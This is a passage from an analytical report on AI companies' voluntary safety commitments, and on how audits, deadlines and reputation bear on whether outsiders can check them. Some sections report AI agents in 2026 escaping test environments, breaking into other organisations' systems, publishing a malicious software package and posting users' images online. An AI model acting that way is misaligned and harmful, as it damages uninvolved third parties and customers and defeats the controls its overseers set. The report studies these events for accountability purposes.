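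Selection could explain part of this, since the dirtiest companies may have had old plants that were expensive to clean up. But they should also have had more improvements that were easy to make. At the least, joining was poor evidence that a company was cleaning up faster than its competitors.

Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger had more mixed results. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that plants owned by members released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants owned by non-members. But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), they found that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents by more than half.

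The difference between pollution and accidents fits the theory of reputation fairly well. An accident has a date and a place, and everyone knows who owns the plant. Pollution figures need careful adjustment before anyone can tell which company is doing worse. But accidents also destroy a company's own equipment and injure its staff, so members had reasons besides reputation to prevent them.

Membership may also have protected companies that did little. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to other companies' share prices after the industry created Responsible Care. If investors trusted the programme, each member could benefit from the group's reputation while leaving others to earn it. AI pledges with many signatories create the same temptation, particularly if newspapers report that "the industry" has promised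 something and nobody tracks each company.

### The Seoul commitments, clause by clause

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish their safety frameworks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Several of the original signatories had published no framework by then and so broke that promise, although it had no more legal force than the rest of the text.

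The deadline made it easy to tell whether a company had published a framework, but not whether the framework was any good. According to Freshfields, a law firm, each framework was to describe the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk intolerable, and the company was to release the details before the summit. Tech Monitor reported that the signatories had not agreed on a precise definition of these thresholds. One company could name a specific test result, while another could write that it would not tolerate a serious increase in the risk of catastrophe. Both would have published thresholds, but outsiders could later check only the first company's.

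The clause on risk assessment is much looser. According to the text in AGORA, companies are to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The same words qualify the promise to consider the results of outside evaluations. Only the company has the authority to decide what is appropriate, so if it never tests a model during training, it can say that it saw no need.

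A developer can have honest reasons for such a qualifier. It may train many small models in a year, and testing each one with outside experts would waste the experts' time. But the companies could have dealt with this through more precise wording, for example by promising to test any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power and to publish a reason whenever they skipped a test. An outsider could then have looked for either the results or the reason.

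The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds is among the hardest to check, though it sounds like the strictest. The company sets the threshold, measures the risk and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. An outsider could establish a breach only from leaked documents, an inspection, or the company's admission that it had released a model above its threshold. A company could also rewrite a threshold it regretted. Outsiders would notice this more easily than a breach, but they would also excuse it more easily.

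### The White House Joint Commitment

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities followed a summer of alarming incidents. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's bots escaped from a testing area and attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026). The Jerusalem Post reported that Anthropic's agents had also broken into other companies' systems. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey published on 22 September, before the midterm elections due on 3 November, three-quarters of Americans said AI companies had not done enough to prevent major damage.

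On 29 September, Trump took questions at the White House with technology chief executives standing behind him. He had already called the new agreement "morally binding", and he now described it as "almost like a constitution, in a way". He released the one-page agreement on Truth Social.

Trump signed the page along with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Later reports list Musk's company as SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both joined the Seoul commitments, were not among the signatories. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company is to put in place:

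1. "Robust internal controls" to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes any problems.
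3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees this work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The page contained no dates and no penalty for a company that ignored it. Duball reported that Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. If models did harm, Trump expected the government to catch those responsible, and he named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA.

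The phrase "morally binding" could have some effect on reputation. If people see the commitment as a matter of honour, they may think worse of a company that breaks it than of one that misses a target. But they would first have to agree that the company had broken the commitment, and moral language does not make "robust" more precise.

Reactions to the agreement were mixed. Zuckerberg called it "a start". Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations said the meeting seemed to show that the government was listening to concerns but still believed regulation holds back innovation. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that existing security laws would punish negligent companies, and safety advocates answered that those laws apply only after the damage is done. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called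 the agreement "in many ways a positive step" that left other questions unanswered.

Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, made the criticism most useful to the theory of reputation. He welcomed independent auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the company's leaders. Under the current agreement, the auditors report to the board, so if they found that a company's controls had failed, customers, rival developers and voters might never hear of it. Reporting to an agency would give at least one outside audience the evidence, even if the agency couldn't impose a fine.

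### The deadlines of December 2026

Trump announced a task force within about a week of the signing, CBS News reported in *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. In mid-October, the task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). On 3 December, its members met the six companies and agreed on dates.

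On 6 December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) listed five voluntary pledges with deadlines. By the end of the year, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

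The new dates made the Joint Commitment more precise but did not make it legally binding. Under the September text, a company that still had no auditor in 2030 could have said it was looking for one. From 1 January 2027, a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is, and a refusal to answer would be informative.

The table shows how the wording of each promise affects what an outsider could establish.

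| Promise | Could an outsider say that a company had broken it? |
|---|---|
| Seoul: publish a safety framework before the summit in France | Yes, if no framework appeared |
| Seoul: assess risks before and during training "as appropriate" | Almost never |
| Seoul: do not develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds | Only with inside evidence or an admission |
| Joint Commitment: have robust internal controls | Rarely, though a serious incident would raise suspicion |
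| Joint Commitment: form an internal team by 31 December 2026 | Only in part, since a company could rename an existing team |
| Joint Commitment: hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if the company cannot name one |
| Joint Commitment: announce a roadmap for controls by 31 December 2026 | Yes, if no roadmap appears |
| Joint Commitment: have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | Only if the company publishes them |
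| Joint Commitment: "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027 | Hardly ever, since a company could say that it had tried |

The promises that outsiders can check are mostly about documents and appointments. The promises that would do most to prevent a disaster, such as those to keep a dangerous model off the market or stop models from hacking other companies, are the hardest to check. Companies might therefore protect their reputations by meeting the easy deadlines for documents and appointments while doing little about their other promises.

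The promise about hacking is a partial exception, because victims can notice an intrusion. If a signatory's model broke into a hospital's computers in February 2027, the victim, the date and the developer might all be known. Lenders and investors penalise governments under those conditions. But the company promised controls meant to ensure that models do not hack, so it could say that it had them and they failed unexpectedly. In Morse and Pratt's terms, it would be claiming an accident. An auditor's report from before the incident would be the best evidence for or against that claim.

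For now, no such report has to exist. Stan notes that the companies have set no date by which the auditors must finish their work, so a company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor on 31 December, even if the audit is never completed. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the auditor's job is to "monitor model safety", which could mean anything from a yearly review of paperwork to daily access to unreleased models.

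The task force is probably best placed to notice if a company misses a deadline, since it set the dates with the companies and can ask them directly. Federal agencies also buy AI systems and influence regulation, so the companies have a reason to keep officials' trust. But Trump signed the commitment himself and presented it as protection for the public. Announcing that a signatory had ignored it would embarrass the White House too, which gives officials a reason to settle privately or interpret the text generously.

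## Have AI companies kept their safety commitments?

The first deadlines under the Joint Commitment fall on 31 December 2026, so it is too early to judge whether its six signatories have kept it. The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 are old enough to judge. Critics have accused most of the leading developers of breaking one or the other, but the alleged breaches vary widely. Customers and regulators should judge a company that publishes a report three weeks late differently from one that never publishes it.

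The table separates four kinds of conduct that critics tend to call broken promises.

| Kind of conduct | What the company does | What its audience can reasonably infer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain breach | Acts against a clear promise that is still in force | It may break other promises too |
| Late performance | Does what it promised, but after the date | It is less reliable about timing, and perhaps needs pressure to act |
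| Rewriting | Changes the text of its own promise | Its current promises may not last |
| Disputed reading | Breaks the promise as critics read it, but not as the company reads it | Little, until somebody settles what the promise meant |

A company that publishes a promised document late is in breach until it publishes, but its audience eventually gets the document. The Chinese developer DeepSeek has no frontier safety framework, but it fits none of the four kinds because it never signed the Seoul commitments.

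### An audit of the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed audit. It scored all sixteen companies that signed the White House commitments on each of the eight commitments. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. The commitments included testing models by attacking them (red-teaming), sharing information about risks, protecting model weights, labelling AI-generated audio and images, and reporting publicly on what models can do.

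The White House text did not define how much a company had to do, so Wang and colleagues turned 30 phrases from it into yes-or-no questions. For the commitment on societal risks, they asked separately whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They also wrote criteria for each answer. To pass the question on trust and safety, a company had to identify such a team publicly and indicate that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

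The researchers assessed 16 companies on 30 questions each, for a total of 480 cases. They used only what the companies had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. Two researchers independently scored every case, giving 1 if the public evidence was sufficient and 0 if it was not. They agreed on 363 cases, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording caused much of the disagreement. A company and its critics will probably disagree more often than two researchers using the same criteria.

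The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but signing early probably did not make companies more diligent. Both groups had more than fifteen months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing business better. This is the selection problem from the research on treaties, which the audit cannot resolve. Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which developers share safety information, and none of the later signatories does. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the average for the September group.

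Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, the numbers produced by training a model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The audit scored each company on whether it had described its cybersecurity for weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff could access the weights. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, with two points out of three, and only Anthropic described an insider-threat programme.

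### When silence looks like a breach

A company scored zero if the researchers found no adequate public evidence of compliance, but only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish such evidence. A company that protected its model weights as promised but didn't disclose how could therefore score zero on that commitment.

Developers have good reason to say little about security, because details could help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this but point out that at least one company met each of the three criteria, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk. Some companies may also have scored zero because the promise didn't fit them, since several signatories mostly build on other companies' models and have few weights of their own to protect.

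The method can also overstate companies' compliance. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or images passed automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. Every company earned the point for reporting what its models can do, which companies would advertise even without a commitment.

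The average of 53% measures how much of the companies' compliance an outsider could confirm from their own publications, so it does not show that they broke the other 47% of their promises. Public evidence still matters because customers and voters cannot give a company credit for security measures they do not know about. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such commitments, stating what they did about each one and whether they would have done it without the commitment.

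Asking companies directly gave similar results. Wang and colleagues cite the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who contacted the seven original signatories for MIT Technology Review a year after they signed and received replies from six. She found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and spending on safety research, but less progress on sharing information and reporting to the public.

### Who met the Seoul deadline?

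Sixteen companies promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025, and four more (01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia) joined them later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, keeps a list of these frameworks. The March 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve, a month after the deadline. At most twelve of the twenty companies therefore met the deadline, and one of them, xAI, had published only a draft. METR's count was still twelve in December 2025.

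METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that six of the eight missing companies had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These six plainly breached their commitment. IBM had summarised its existing AI governance, and Samsung had published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices. Both could argue that they had published something, although METR did not count either document as a framework for severe risks.

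The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, judged the companies more harshly nine days after the deadline. It found that ten of the original sixteen signatories had not fully kept the promise. Six received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-.

| Who counted | When | Which companies | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | The 16 original signatories | Whether the company had publicly met every part of the promise | 10 had not |
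| METR | March 2025 | All developers, including the 20 signatories | Whether the company had published a frontier safety framework | 12 had |
| METR | December 2025 | All developers, including the 20 signatories | The same | 12 had |

The counts differ mainly because The Midas Project judged the frameworks' contents, while METR counted the frameworks that existed and said it did not endorse them. Meta is on METR's list, but The Midas Project said it fell short. The Midas Project also found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The two organisations also started from different lists of companies, since The Midas Project's sixteen did not include the four later signatories.

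In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft contained all three. So between six and twelve of the twenty signatories had kept the promise, depending on how strictly one reads it.

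None of the three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, point out that five signatories from elsewhere had not published one either. The proportion was higher among the Chinese signatories (three of three, against five of seventeen), but three companies are too few to conclude much about a country.

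One possible explanation is that Chinese developers answer mainly to their government. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) notes that China already regulates advanced AI and that publishing one's own rules is much less of a norm in Chinese corporate culture. Since August 2023, Chinese providers of public chatbots and similar services have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Zhang and colleagues say that these rules deal mostly with content and ordinary security, and much less with the catastrophic risks that the Seoul frameworks were meant to cover.

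Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, also made a domestic pledge in December 2024 to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards. Outsiders can confirm little of this. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a social enterprise working on AI safety in China, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of their risk evaluations. Domestic regulation does not excuse the three signatories, because they promised the British and South Korean governments a published framework and the text had no exemption for companies that were already regulated.

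Zhipu (now Z.ai) and the French developer Mistral still had no framework in June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline. A delay that long is hard to explain by a lack of time.

### Google and xAI publish late

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until 16 April. A model card is a short document on a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised in the White House commitments to publish reports on all significant new models it released to the public. Google said the release was experimental and that it would publish documentation when the model became generally available.

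The case involves both a delay and a dispute over what the commitment required. The White House text made no exception for experimental releases, and paying subscribers could use the model from the first day, so Google's reading is the weaker one. Still, Google did publish after a delay of only about three weeks. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was meeting them and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks.

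xAI was later, and by its own timetable. On 10 February 2025, the day of the Seoul deadline, it published a draft framework that would apply only to future models, and said that a revised version would follow within three months. That date passed without an announcement. xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, in July, and published its finished framework on 20 August, more than six months after the Seoul deadline and three months after the date it had chosen for itself.

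xAI could say that it met the original deadline with a draft. But it had set the May date freely, knew how much work remained, and gave no public reason for missing it. Its audience therefore learned more from the missed date in May than from the draft in February.

### The review that NPR reported

In July 2026, NPR stations carried WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), which covered the fourth edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), an outside review of the leading developers. The index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI.

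The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June 2026, mostly from company documents, research papers and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades.

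Anthropic ranked first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

These grades are a poor guide to whether companies keep their word. A developer could keep every promise and still fail because it had promised very little. One of the six areas covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company scored above a D+ in it. Only one of the 37 indicators covers the Seoul commitments. The institute also concedes that it cannot verify what companies report and has to assume they are telling the truth.

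The panel is open to criticism too. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their models' weights, whose customers can add the safety controls they need. This objection to the grade doesn't explain why Mistral never published the framework it had promised.

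The review's most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models came close to dangerous limits. This finding depends much less on the reviewers' opinions, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts. In the version of Meta's framework that METR quoted in December 2025, Meta wrote that it would "stop development" of a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. The reviewers judged that Meta had since backed away from such commitments, and that Google DeepMind had effectively voided those in its earlier frameworks.

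Companies were publishing longer frameworks at the same time. The institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union. This suggests that developers were writing more detailed rules because the law would soon require them, while dropping the promises that they had only a reputational reason to keep.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's rewrite drew the most criticism because its original promise had been unusually strong. When it published the first frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of the policy, including five since February 2026.

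Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that promise. Under the new text, whether Anthropic would consider a pause depends partly on what its competitors are doing. Anthropic cited a collective action problem, in which a developer that stops while others carry on loses its place at the frontier, and the world may be no safer. Fudenberg and Koh's model of an AI race gives this argument some support, except where the danger is high enough for a firm to hold back on its own.

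But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it already had competitors. The unconditional promise was meant to bind it when stopping became expensive. METR had helped Anthropic develop the original policy. Zhang and colleagues report that METR's policy director nonetheless called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for potentially catastrophic risks from AI, and worried that without clear thresholds the danger could rise gradually without setting off an alarm.

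By the definitions used here, Anthropic rewrote its promise and did not breach it. It announced the change, and nobody has shown that it had already built a model that the old policy would have required it to stop. But outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic expected to build such a model soon. If it did, the rewrite is nearly as strong evidence of unreliability as a breach would have been, but the evidence is much weaker if Anthropic had merely concluded that the policy was badly designed.

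The new version also did not change Anthropic's Seoul promise about models whose risks stay above its thresholds. That promise has no condition about competitors, and Google, Meta and OpenAI made it too. None of these companies can remove the promise by editing its own framework, although each can still change the thresholds.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had added a clause to its Preparedness Framework allowing it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical review of the companies' policies, describes the clause as permission to lower the bar if a rival ships first.

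OpenAI said that before relaxing any safeguards, it would confirm that the risks had changed, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and publicly announce the adjustment. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the rival's.

A conditional promise can be more believable than an unconditional one. Few people might believe a company that promised to hold back a profitable model indefinitely, even while a competitor sold a similar one. Conditions can also encourage restraint if each developer knows that the others will hold back only as long as it does, as in tit for tat.

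OpenAI's clause does this badly, however, because OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival's safeguards are comparable. Developers know little about one another's internal controls and have a commercial interest in assuming they are weak. If several developers adopt similar clauses, one careless release could allow all the others to relax their safeguards, and each could truthfully say that it had followed its framework. The Future of Life Institute warns that such conditions encourage a collective race to the bottom. The clause would work better if an outside body decided when a competitor had triggered it.

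The clause also narrows what critics could call a breach. Under the earlier framework, they could have used the term if OpenAI had weakened its safeguards in response to a rival. Now they could do so only if OpenAI also skipped one of the steps it had listed.

### Did OpenAI skip its own risk tiers?

California's SB 53, which requires the largest developers to follow their own frameworks, took effect in January 2026. Developers still choose most of what goes into a framework. In September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that The Midas Project had accused OpenAI of breaking this law at least three times.

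OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In it, the company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would give the model a tier from one to three for each risk and apply the safeguards required at that tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the system cards, the safety documents that accompanied these releases, included any tiers.

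OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to serious risks. It said the newer document explains how those practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI also disclosed bad news about Astra, which it rated "Critical", the highest rating for cyber risk.

This defence works better for cyberattacks than for loss of control. According to The Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of loss of control, so the older tests could not have substituted for the missing tier. The gap was also badly timed, given that OpenAI's bots escaped in July.

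The public system cards contained no tiers. The dispute is over whether the framework required OpenAI to publish them there, and whether OpenAI had assigned them privately. If OpenAI can produce internal assessments with a tier for each model, it may have kept the promise without showing anyone. If it never assigned the tiers, it plainly broke a rule it had written only months before. Unlike a dispute over the Seoul commitments, this one could be settled authoritatively, because the state can investigate and seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

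### Promises kept at a cost

Kept promises attract less attention than broken ones, but in a few cases a company seems to have given up money, time or customers.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stronger protections, called ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it could not clearly rule it out. Zhang and colleagues report that the company activated the protections as a precaution, making the model's weights harder to steal and the model harder to trick into giving dangerous answers.

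This was a real test of the policy, since Anthropic could have settled the doubt in its own favour, but a fairly mild one, because the release went ahead. Anthropic kept its promise, but it first made part of it easier to keep. Version 2.2 of its policy, published the same month, narrowed the range of insiders that its ASL-3 security had to withstand.

A stronger case would be a developer that stopped training a model. Voss (2026) reports in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and error) in August 2026, after Astra received its "Critical" rating. Voss adds that some business customers lost access mid-task without warning. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for a model with this rating even during development, so a pause would be expected if the safeguards were not ready.

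If the report is accurate, OpenAI accepted a visible commercial loss to follow its own rules. The Midas Project accused it of ignoring those rules in releases made within weeks of the reported pause. But a single news report is weak evidence for such an important case. OpenAI released Astra in early September, so any pause delayed the model only briefly.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws across the major operating systems and browsers and could write working attacks without human guidance. In June it offered the public a successor with more safeguards, Fable 5. Anthropic had already dropped its promise to pause, so the restriction is better evidence of caution than of a promise kept. A company may hold back a dangerous product because it fears a disaster, a lawsuit or the government's reaction, regardless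 of what its framework requires.

The clearest financial sacrifice concerned military use. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta rewrote their own rules to drop earlier bans on military work, but Anthropic kept limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, the company refused and lost the contract.

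Outsiders can see when a company refuses a contract, but they have much more trouble learning how a customer uses a model it already has. Reporters later asked Dario Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in an American strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. According to the Future of Life Institute, Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision.

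## What has it cost AI companies to break or rewrite a promise?

For decades, economists have estimated what misconduct costs companies, mostly from share prices. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn. When news of misconduct breaks, the price should fall by the expected cost of fines, lawsuits and repairs, plus the value of any business the company will lose because people trust it less. Researchers can estimate this reputational loss by subtracting the other costs from the total fall.

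### Harming strangers and cheating partners

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) used this method in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* to study companies that had broken environmental law. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, they collected 478 violations from 1980 to 2000 and measured unusual movements in each company's share price over the two days around the first press report. They had figures for the fines in 148 cases. The companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, leaving almost no loss to attribute to damaged reputation.

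Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, got the same result from the original data and then examined newer cases. In those, share prices fell less than in the original cases, although the average legal penalty was higher. The reputational loss was still too small to distinguish from zero.

Accounting fraud has very different consequences. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 companies that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator, pursued between 1978 and 2002 for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, meaning lower future sales and more expensive contracts and finance, was over 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined.

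In the fraud cases, the researchers also had to allow for the false accounts, which had inflated the companies' share prices. For each dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar when the truth came out, plus about 36 cents from legal penalties and $2.71 from damage to its reputation.

In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017) studied companies that British financial authorities had penalised. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the fines, but they followed only misconduct that harmed customers or investors, not third parties. The usual explanation is that third parties often do no business with the company. People who live downstream of a leaking factory often buy nothing from its owner, so they cannot offer it worse terms, and the customers who could have lost nothing. A lender who relied on a company's false accounts,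 however, has to decide whether to believe the next set.

One weakness of these estimates is that the remainder after legal costs also reflects anything else investors learned from the news, such as that the managers were incompetent as well as dishonest. The difference between pollution and fraud is large enough to hold even if the estimates are quite inaccurate, but the ratio of 7.5 is not a reliable guide to other fields.

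### Who is the victim of a broken safety promise?

Most frontier safety promises mainly protect people who have no contract with the developer. For example, a promise not to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon protects the whole population. Evidence from pollution cases suggests that breaking such a promise would cost a company little beyond any legal penalty.

The incidents of 2026 affected both outsiders and customers. In *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (2026), Brinsa describes how three Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations during tests, because someone had left the test machines connected to the internet. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. These victims had no part in the tests. In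 September, OpenAI said that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users, its own customers, on outside websites.

The comparison with pollution is also imperfect because an AI company's customers may be exposed to the same risk as the people harmed. Someone who buys paint runs no risk from the factory's leaking pipe, but a bank that buys an AI agent installs a model closely related to the one that broke out of its test. The bank can learn from harm to someone else what might happen to its own systems. Promises about containment and security should therefore matter more to customers than promises about biological weapons, although a breach of either may first harm someone else.

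Empty promises can also harm staff. A researcher who turned down a higher salary because a developer had promised to put safety first has lost something if the promise was empty, much like an investor who relied on false financial accounts.

### Customers and investors

No published market study, survey or experiment appears to isolate what a broken AI safety promise costs a developer. One reason is that OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they made their most controversial changes, so there was no daily share price to study. Google and Meta are publicly traded, but they are so large that ordinary price movements could hide a real loss. If a broken promise cost a $3 trillion company $3 billion in future business, its share price should fall by 0.1%, but it often moves by 1% in a day for other reasons.

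A survey experiment would be easier. Researchers could show business buyers two suppliers that are identical except that one has broken a pledge, and ask what discount they would want before choosing that one. Until somebody does this, the evidence consists of individual cases.

The most prominent case is Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that the company later raised money at a valuation above OpenAI's and filed to go public. Investors as a group did not abandon it. But its sales were also growing very fast, reaching $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The higher valuation therefore shows only that the good news outweighed any loss of trust.

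Investors may even have welcomed the change. Stopping training means giving up revenue, so a shareholder who cares only about profit gains when a company withdraws a promise to stop. It would be odd to expect investors to enforce that promise. They have more reason to object if a company misleads them about risks that could bankrupt it.

The timing makes the effect of the rewrite even harder to measure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the same day that Dario Amodei met the Secretary of War to discuss the company's limits on military use. Three days later, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Any change in sales or sign-ups that spring could therefore reflect this highly publicised dispute rather than the rewrite.

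There is less evidence about how customers reacted. No list of cancelled contracts has surfaced for OpenAI after the missing risk tiers, for Google after its late model card, or for the six companies that had published no framework by the Seoul deadline. Customers may not have cared or may not have known. But businesses rarely explain in public why they changed supplier, and a developer that loses a contract over a broken promise has good reason to keep quiet about it. Large customers can also write their own security terms into a contract, and may then pay little attention to what the supplier has promised everyone else.

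### Staff and government buyers

Employees are better placed than customers to notice a breach, and at least one case suggests they sometimes act on it. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to use over four years for work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team never came close to getting its share and that OpenAI repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

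Leike wrote publicly that safety had taken second place to new products, and joined Anthropic within weeks. OpenAI had lost a leading safety researcher to a direct competitor, the sort of penalty the theory of reputation predicts. However, Leike described a long disagreement about priorities that included the missing chips. Six months earlier, Sutskever had joined the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, so he might have left anyway. The departures did not visibly slow OpenAI's releases.

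Government buyers have shown little interest in whether companies keep their safety promises. In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, even though xAI was two months past its own deadline for publishing a finished safety framework. Officials may have judged that xAI's record on paperwork was irrelevant to the work they wanted, or they may have wanted several suppliers so as not to depend on one.

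### What Anthropic lost by holding to its limits

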